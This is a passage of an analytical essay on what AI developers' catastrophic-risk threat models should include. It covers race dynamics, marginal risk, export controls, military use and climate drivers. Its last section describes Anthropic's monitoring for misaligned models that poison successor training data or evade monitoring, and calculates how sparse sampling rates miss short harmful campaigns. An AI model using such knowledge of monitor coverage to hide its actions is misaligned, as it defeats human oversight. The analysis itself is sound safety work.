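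Having evidence doesn't make a developer the right organisation to model the whole problem. A developer knows what people ask its models, but much less about a country's tax revenue or how well its courts work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI capability to mass unemployment and then to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and by meeting people's basic needs. Governments have far more control over both than developers do.

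Structural risk creates a further difficulty for the conclusion. If changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, one developer's precautions will achieve little. A company could still use a structural threat model to decide which laws to support, which evidence to share, or which agreements to seek with its rivals, but safety frameworks mainly govern decisions about training and release.

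The proponents of these accounts also mostly look beyond developers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the work, and call for shared norms and institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that would each monitor one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. In her paper on company frameworks, she asks developers to revise their policies but also proposes additional frameworks and regulation.

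The premises therefore support a more modest conclusion than the argument draws. A developer should measure its own contribution to slow and indirect harms, share the results with people who can study the rest, and revise its existing threat models where their findings require it. It may be reluctant to measure these harms or share the results, because published evidence that users prefer conversations that weaken their judgement could create pressure to change a popular product.

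## Competition between companies and states as a driver

Of the outside conditions a developer could include in a threat model, competition affects the developer itself most directly. A food crisis might change who wants to misuse an AI model, but a rival's launch date can change how long the developer tests its model and which safeguards are ready at release. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't detect this competitive pressure.

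### Pressure inside a company

Suppose, as an invented example, that testers have a 20% chance each week of finding a dangerous flaw in a new model. With eight weeks of testing, the chance of releasing the model with the flaw unnoticed is 17%. If a rival announces a launch and managers halve the schedule, that chance rises to 41%, even though the model's capabilities are the same.

Rapid progress can also make test results out of date. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

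Safeguards take money and computing power that a company could spend on its next model. A rival that skips the kind of monitoring OpenAI made mandatory after the Hugging Face breach has more computing power left for training. OpenAI required the monitoring despite this disadvantage, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the company's new safeguards as guiding the pace of development.

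Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused this. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

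### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model, with five variables, of teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | Two or more |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random | 0 to *µ* |
| *s* | The level of safety a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
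| *µ* | How much capability matters compared with taking risks | Above 0 |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning | 0 to 1 |

Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its level of safety *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

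Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at a safety level of *s* = 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team, since its AI would succeed about 80% of the time, so it gains about 0.008. It loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. They no longer benefit from further cuts at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

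When teams have no information about capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
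|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing about capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in all these cases. Less intuitively, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would reduce either the enmity or the number of teams.

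The percentages depend heavily on *µ*, which nobody knows how to measure, so they are not forecasts. If *µ* were 2 in the first example, both teams would choose complete safety. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, that there is a single race with a clear finish, and that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* questioned the last assumption, arguing that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

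The model is most useful for showing that the number of rivals and the hostility between them help determine whether a developer's precautions last. An analysis of only that developer's precautions would miss this.

### What experts think of the danger

In the best available survey, experts rated competition among the most severe AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

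The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. "Competitive dynamics" meant that developers or states racing for advantage become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies continued as they were, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%.

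With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the chance for competition fell to 7%, while the chances for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both remained at 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger reductions may reflect higher starting points. Starting points can't fully explain this result, because competition started below the other two and ended further below them. The experts may think rivalry is easier to reduce, but the researchers didn't ask them which countermeasures would work.

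The study is better evidence that competition deserves attention than of how likely a catastrophe is. Its probabilities are probably too high, because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Its definition of catastrophe also includes a financial loss that kills nobody. The 16.6% can't be added to the figures for other risks, since a race might cause harm by encouraging a company to release a dangerous model, and the same disaster would then be counted in two categories. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not among the five most popular choices.

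*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action is not enough. When a developer slows down for safety, everyone shares the benefit, but only that developer loses ground to its competitors.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Competition already affects the safety commitments AI companies make. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same.

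Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, abandoned that approach. Anthropic now reasons from the risk to the whole "ecosystem" of developers, and separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Version 3.4 was still the newest on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page. Earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, so the change was less sharp than it may seem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, accepts that readers could easily have thought the old promises were more binding than they were.

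Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND described its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

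The policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
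| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

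Neither commitment to delay applies in the most worrying case, where Anthropic has a close rival with poor safeguards, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in circumstances the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's commitments may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic might therefore "imminently" have a highly capable model, which would satisfy the first half of the first commitment. The company would still need clear evidence that no competitor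 was close.

Competition makes evidence about rivals harder to get. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did not want to disclose anything that could accelerate other developers. The race model partly supports this decision, because knowing about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But Anthropic's second commitment depends on knowing how good rivals' safeguards are. Companies could disclose more about their safeguards while keeping their research methods secret, though an outsider can't always judge a safeguard without knowing how capable the model is.

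### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a kind of system poses, whatever other developers do, while marginal risk is the risk that one more system adds. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a careless rival's model, a second model offering the same help may add little marginal risk, but the absolute risk is still high.

A company that considered only absolute risk might withhold a well-protected model, leaving defenders without a useful tool while criminals used a rival's model. Analysing marginal risk avoids that mistake, but marginal risk is easy to underestimate. Anthropic says a marginal risk analysis takes account of risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. In a race, some of those risks are avoidable, because rivals respond to the company's own behaviour.

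In the race model, a new team can add risk mostly by changing what the other teams do. Two teams with *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no information each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third team enters with the same safety level and nobody reacts, the chance stays at 50%, and the newcomer's marginal risk appears to be zero. But when all three teams adjust, each lowers its safety level to one-third, and the chance of disaster rises by 17 percentage points to 67%.

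The other problem is risk creep, which the Frontier Model Forum warns about. It happens when companies judge each release against a baseline that earlier releases have raised. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and companies accept any release that increases the current risk by no more than a fifth. The first release raises the chance to 1.2%, the second to 1.44% and the fifth to about 2.5%. Each company has followed the rule, yet the risk has more than doubled. A fixed ceiling of 1.2% would have stopped the second release.

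OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a marginal-risk clause that could allow this kind of creep. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and it can lower them only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
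- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim

The last condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming weaker than its rival's, but they could still fall most of the way to the rival's level. If the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of attacks, OpenAI's could fall from 99% to 61% and satisfy this condition. The first condition is supposed to prevent that, but it is least effective when the rival is most careless, because attackers who can already get what they want elsewhere gain little from weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model. The company could therefore conclude that the overall risk had barely changed. The clause doesn't specify whether to measure later changes from the original baseline or from the new one.

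The clause covers both of OpenAI's capability thresholds, including "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The clause may change when the company finishes rewriting the framework.

Anthropic has more procedural protection. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly on the argument that its own marginal contribution is small, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, must both approve. These rules make a weak argument harder to hide, but they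 don't limit the total risk, and Anthropic itself decides when they apply.

A developer could limit creep by publishing both estimates and measuring marginal risk from a fixed date. It should also estimate, at least roughly, how its rivals will respond.

### Automated research and the balance of power

Governments compete too, and AI companies can affect that competition. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

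Suppose a company is a year ahead of its closest foreign rival and doubles its rate of progress, as the threshold describes. If the rival's rate stays the same, the company's lead a year later will equal two years of progress at the old rate. The rival's government might respond by trying to steal the model, sabotage the company's data centres or speed up its own programme with fewer precautions.

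A developer can model those responses without predicting which government will win. The analysis would help it decide how much to spend on security, when to start, and how widely to share news of a breakthrough. Strong security can take years to build, so a company that waits for a test to confirm the acceleration may start too late.

Anthropic connects security to international politics in its recommendations for the industry. At one threshold, it recommends that a developer defend its models against the strongest plausible attackers that have not joined a credible safety regime. Participants in such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their models. A change in relations between states would therefore change which safeguards a developer needs, which is a good reason to include those relations in a threat model for theft.

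### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI development. Chinese developers could still use Nvidia's chips without importing them, through overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to such remote use. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

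The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

An American developer could have modelled what its rivals would do if a rule cut off their access to chips. A company that can't train a strong model has more reason to steal one or copy one through distillation. The analysis would have helped the developer decide whether to strengthen its security and its checks on suspicious customers before the rule took effect. It would also have helped the developer estimate how long rivals would take to catch up, and whether it had time for more testing.

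Chip controls might slow a race by delaying some competitors, or make it more dangerous by increasing enmity. In the race model with *µ* = 1 and no information, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster. If controls removed one team but doubled the enmity among the rest, the chance would rise to 75%. Nobody has measured how chip controls affect enmity, so the example shows only that risk can rise even when there are fewer competitors.

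Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while working with China on AI safety. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. His company would benefit from controls that slow its Chinese competitors.

### Military use

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly armed forces can use AI to choose targets. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

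Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public evidence is therefore not enough to establish whether an AI model contributed to the deaths.

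A developer could still have modelled this kind of failure before supplying a military customer. An AI system can pass a test of its abilities by accurately summarising an old record, even if the building in that record has since become a school. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how much time people have to check. The real number of reviewers is not public, but if 20 officers had split 1,000 targets equally and worked for 24 hours straight, each would have had less than half an hour per target.

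That analysis would have helped the developer decide whether to supply the system for targeting, and on what terms. For example, the contract could require that the software show the age of its sources, that any building that might contain civilians be checked again, and that records be kept for an investigation. Military secrecy might prevent the developer from seeing those records, but the developer could ask for an independent investigator with access, because it will struggle to prevent another disaster if it can't find out how its model contributed to the first.

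The deaths at Minab fall well below the thresholds for catastrophe in most company frameworks. The same combination of old information, speed and misplaced trust could be far more destructive in a crisis between nuclear powers. Anthropic expects that its threat model for misaligned AI may eventually apply to systems inside governments. But that threat model concerns sabotage, and an AI system that helped a hurried officer act on old data might be working as intended.

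### Whether modelling rivals is an excuse to race

Critics can object that, given the conflict of interest discussed earlier, a company that studies its rivals will always find a reason to go faster. It can argue that it must beat careless rivals to protect the world, or that it can take more risks itself because its rivals are careful. Anthropic's policy gives this objection some support, because the same revision that added its reasoning about the ecosystem also weakened the company's promise to pause.

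Leaving rivals out of the threat model would only hide their influence on the company's decisions. The race model also shows why a good analysis of competition doesn't automatically support racing. In the first example, each of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both agreed to complete safety and kept the agreement, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. Both teams would therefore do best to seek an agreement they could verify. Antitrust law may limit what companies can agree among themselves.

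Amodei believes that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet he proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is his account of his own company.

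A developer can make competition harder to use as an excuse by deciding in advance which findings about its rivals would make it slow down. Anthropic, for example, has committed to delay if it has a clear lead. A developer could also strengthen its safeguards as soon as it finds evidence of a more dangerous world, but require independent approval before using such evidence to weaken them.

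## Environmental change and when a distant driver is worth modelling

Drought, heat and crop failure are much further removed from an AI developer than a rival's launch. They affect people the company has never dealt with, often over decades, and they fail every published inclusion test when considered as risks in their own right. An argument for including environmental change in an AI developer's threat models would therefore probably justify including most other drivers too.

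### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Research on global catastrophes has often looked for single events that could kill most of humanity, such as an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, argue that this focus is too narrow. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

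The hazard is the outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. If the hazard is an earthquake, for example, a city is vulnerable if its buildings would collapse in one, and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. The formula shows how a risk can grow while the hazard stays the same, though Liu and colleagues put no numbers into it.

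Their "boring apocalypses" are slow collapses in which ordinary weaknesses, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops, combine without any spectacular event. Societies create some vulnerabilities by omission, such as having no alternative food supply for a volcanic winter. They create others by negligence or on purpose, as when intelligence services keep quiet about software flaws they hope to exploit.

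In the earlier pandemic example, the pathogen is the hazard, and an AI model might help someone make it. A famine doesn't change the pathogen, but it increases vulnerability by leaving people weaker and hospitals poorer, and it may increase exposure by driving families into crowded camps.

Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so extreme that resilience hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. An AI system able to overpower all of humanity would arguably be another. Environmental change therefore deserves more attention in threat models for pandemics or attacks on power grids, where the state of society affects the death toll, than in those for a sudden AI takeover.

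*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. An asteroid impact could raise dust that spreads through the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, so a method of growing food with little sunlight would help against all three.

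This suggests that an AI developer could group drivers by the weakness they act on. If famine, war and economic collapse would all leave hospitals unable to cope, the company can model overwhelmed hospitals once. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure doesn't become a priority just because it helps against several risks, since its cost and effectiveness also matter.

### Climate change as a threat multiplier

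In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues give four reasons to study catastrophic climate change. Climate change played a role in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in five mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as international conflict or epidemics. It could strain many systems until they fail together, and it could leave humanity unable to recover from a separate catastrophe. They call this last danger a "latent risk", one that stays dormant until conditions change.

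In three of these four reasons, climate change is a driver that acts largely through something else. The evidence for the intermediate steps is uneven. For the four largest maize-producing regions, Kemp and colleagues cite a 7% yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production at 2 °C of warming, rising to 86% at 4 °C. They are much more cautious about conflict, describing its relationship with climate change as complicated and climate change as "possibly" a risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists. Their caution matters for AI misuse because the claim that drought would lead more groups to attempt an attack depends on the link to conflict.

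They also mapped where extreme heat might coincide with fragile governments, nuclear weapons and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. In their scenario, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. The map makes the chain imagined earlier, from a drought to a seized laboratory, look less arbitrary. But it uses today's levels of political fragility, and an overlap doesn't show that one problem would cause another.

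Two months later, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie objected in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that the scenario behind these figures assumes a coal-dependent world with no climate policy in 2100, which they consider implausible. The high-end scenario they consider more plausible leads to 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Projected economic damage in that range is roughly 2 to 15% of global output, and they expect most countries to keep getting richer. They agree that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but argue that implausible scenarios already get too much attention. The two most extreme emissions scenarios account for about half of scenario mentions in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's recent reports on climate impacts.

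Kemp and colleagues replied that counting mentions is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection, because a study can use an extreme scenario to estimate crop yields without assessing whether a government would survive. Their original paper cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% discussed extreme health impacts or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. However, the criticism of the scenario is still valid, and it particularly weakens the 2 billion figure.

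Burgess and colleagues add that exaggerated fears can themselves cause harm. Inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion programmes in several countries. An AI company has less power than a government, but it could also use an alarming forecast to justify a rash decision.

Much of this dispute concerns the second half of the century. Over the few years that matter most to a release decision, one very bad harvest or heatwave is a bigger concern than the warming trend.

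### AI's own energy and water use

Environmental stress might make an AI catastrophe more likely or more deadly, which is the link discussed so far. A drought, for example, could worsen an AI-assisted pandemic. AI also uses electricity and water, which can add to environmental stress. These two links are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For instance, a data centre could drain a local river without making any AI model more dangerous.

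The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their share of global demand would rise from 1.5% to about 3%. In November the agency was still warning of a possible doubling by 2030, Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). These totals include ordinary computing, but the IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030.

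The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or roughly 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. AI's indirect effects could be larger. Faster economic growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI to save energy could cut consumption by about 3% if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them.

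Estimates of data centres' water use vary widely, partly because researchers differ in what they include. Rystad Energy, a research firm, counted only the water that data centres use directly for cooling and estimated 222 billion litres for 2025, according to Down To Earth. A United Nations University institute estimated the water footprint of the electricity that data centres will use in 2030 at 9.3 trillion litres, as reported in NDTV's *Water Use By AI Data Centres May Equal Needs Of 1.3 Billion*. The second figure is about 42 times the first, although part of the gap comes from growth between the two years.

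Harvard researchers estimated that 472 large data centres in the United States use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for electricity generation and the rest for cooling (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026). A company that reported only its cooling water could therefore leave out most of its water use.

Figures for AI alone are less certain because the large technology companies don't clearly separate it from their other computing. A study described in Business Today's *AI now consumes more water than the global bottled water industry* (2025) relied on company reports and general benchmarks. Madhyamam reports that the study put AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its water use at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. People drink about 450 billion litres of bottled water a year, which is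 well above the lower estimate, so the study only partly supports the headline.

None of these figures shows that AI's resource use could cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* comes closest. It describes a pathway from demand for AI, through energy-intensive data centres and carbon-intensive electricity, to "environmental harm" rather than catastrophe, and it assigns the pathway no probability or severity. The strongest case for concern is that climate damage accumulates from many sources that each look small. That is a good reason to reduce data centres' emissions, but the same argument applies to steel, cement and air travel.

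### What developers' frameworks cover

Neither link appears in the major developers' frameworks and threat models discussed so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't list environmental harm among the catastrophic risks they track, and none of these threat models uses drought, heat or crop failure to adjust the risk from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise treats environmental risk as one that frontier companies don't usually base their capability tests on. The EU Code, however, touches on both links.

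A catastrophic-risk framework can reasonably leave out AI's resource use. The harm depends on how much electricity a company uses and how power stations generate it, which capability tests don't measure. Companies can manage this harm through environmental reporting, contracts for clean power and the choice of sites. The case for leaving out the effect of environmental stress on AI risk is less clear, because ordinary environmental reporting doesn't cover that effect either.

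### A two-part test for drivers

A developer could decide whether to include a driver by asking how much it changes the risk and whether knowing this would change a decision. Let *D* be the driver and *C* a catastrophe involving AI. The driver's contribution to the risk is:

P(*D*) × [P(*C*|*D*) − P(*C*|not *D*)]

P(*D*) is the chance that the driver occurs, P(*C*|*D*) is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and P(*C*|not *D*) is the chance if it doesn't. The result is the difference between the total risk and the risk if the driver never occurred. The table applies the formula to two drivers over the same period, using invented inputs.

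| | Harvest shock | Great-power crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the driver | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with it | 1.2% | 3% |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.01 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Share of the total risk | About 1% | About 29% |

The crisis contributes 40 times as much to the risk as the harvest shock, because it is four times as likely and raises the risk ten times as much when it happens. A company with time to study only one should study the crisis.

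The formula works only if the driver causes the increase. Suppose wars cause both famines and biological attacks. Catastrophes would then be more common in famine years even if hunger had no effect on the attackers, and using the formula would attribute some of the risk from war to famine.

Comparing probabilities also misses drivers that make a catastrophe worse without making it more likely, as environmental stress may often do. A developer can account for these drivers by comparing expected deaths instead. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 2 million people in a normal year and 3 million after a harvest shock. Without harvest shocks, expected deaths from the pandemic are 10,000. A 5% chance of such a shock adds 250 (5% × 0.5% × 1 million), an increase of 2.5%.

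The second part of the test can overturn the ranking from the first. Learning that a great-power crisis is likely might persuade a company to strengthen its defences against foreign spies a year earlier. But if the company has already built the best defences it can, and would make the same release decisions either way, further study of the crisis is a poor use of its time.

A driver that adds little risk can also justify a cheap precaution. During a severe heatwave, for example, a grid operator might cut power to the computers that monitor an AI system for dangerous behaviour. The company could decide to install backup power, or to program the AI system to stop if monitoring stops, without a theory of climate and conflict.

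On these invented numbers, a harvest shock wouldn't justify its own threat model, but it could justify a line in the biological weapons threat model stating how many more people an outbreak would kill if food were short. A developer could take that figure from public health researchers and update it once a year.

### Where the test fails

The table's values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Kemp and colleagues describe climate damage as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which experts don't know the probabilities, the exact chain of causes or even the range of outcomes. Suppose a harvest shock has a 2 to 20% chance of happening and would increase the risk by zero to 1 percentage point. Its contribution is then between zero and 0.2 percentage points. If the crisis has a 5 to 40% chance of happening and would increase the risk by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, its contribution is between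 0.025 and 1.6 percentage points. These ranges overlap, so the harvest shock might still contribute more than the crisis.

A developer can still work backwards from the crisis in the table. To contribute as much, a harvest shock with a 5% chance of happening would have to raise the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, from 1% to 9%. Experts may agree that 8 points is too high even if they can't agree on the true increase.

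Kemp and colleagues suggest the minimax rule for such cases, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes, without using probabilities. The rule suits cheap precautions against irreversible harm, but it is much less useful for choosing which drivers to model, because an analyst can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any of them.

Drivers that act together cause a different problem. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that knocks out electricity just before a deadly heatwave. Neither event looks as dangerous alone. The social harms discussed earlier can compound in a similar way. Suppose the figures in the table hold when only one driver occurs, but a harvest shock during a great-power crisis raises the risk to 10%, perhaps because governments ban food exports and stop sharing information about outbreaks.

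If the two drivers are independent, they coincide 1% of the time, and the total risk is about 1.48%, compared with 1.4% without harvest shocks. Harvest shocks therefore contribute nearly 0.08 percentage points, about eight times as much as when the company studied them alone. If half of all harvest shocks happened during a crisis, they would contribute 0.18 percentage points. A company that tested each driver separately and discarded the small ones could miss most of this added risk. But it can't test every combination, since 20 drivers form 190 pairs and more than a thousand groups of three.

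The test also can't be applied to a driver nobody has thought of, because there is no *D* to put into the formula. Avin and colleagues propose looking for unfamiliar combinations of failing systems and spread mechanisms, which might reveal some of these drivers. A developer can also start from the vulnerability and ask what would happen if the number of attacks tripled or hospitals lost half their staff, whatever the reason. If its safeguards would fail in either case, the developer has found a weakness without having to predict the drought, war or other event that would expose it.

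## How scope affects which risks are detected

A threat model influences which risks a company notices because it guides which tests the company runs, which records it keeps and which results it treats as warnings. A company may hold evidence of a danger it has never considered, but its staff have no reason to look for that evidence and no threshold for acting on it.

### Tests, logs and alarms

Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI includes eight pathways, in one of which a model poisons the training data of its successors. Anthropic therefore tests whether its models can hide their actions, and it runs automated monitors over its staff's use of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the monitors look for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways and for general warning signs such as deception or attempts to avoid monitoring.

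Anthropic also has to decide how closely to monitor each kind of activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one monitor that reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions AI agents take in the most common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of everything else. These rates reflect a judgement about where harm is likely, so choosing them is partly a decision about scope.

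At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads about 1 in 500 exchanges. If a harmful project takes 100 exchanges, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them, and if it takes 1,000, the chance is 86%. Light sampling can therefore reveal a long campaign but will usually miss a short one. According to the same commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in traffic that it sampled at this rate.

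### Coverage and detection

Suppose, with invented figures, that a narrow set of threat models covers 60% of the total risk and that the company detects 80% of the risk within it. The company then detects 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, of the total. A broad set covers 95% of the total risk, but the same staff have more to watch and detect only 45% of the risk it covers, or about 43% of the total. The company therefore detects less after widening its scope. The broad set does better only if the company can detect more than about 51% of the risk it covers.

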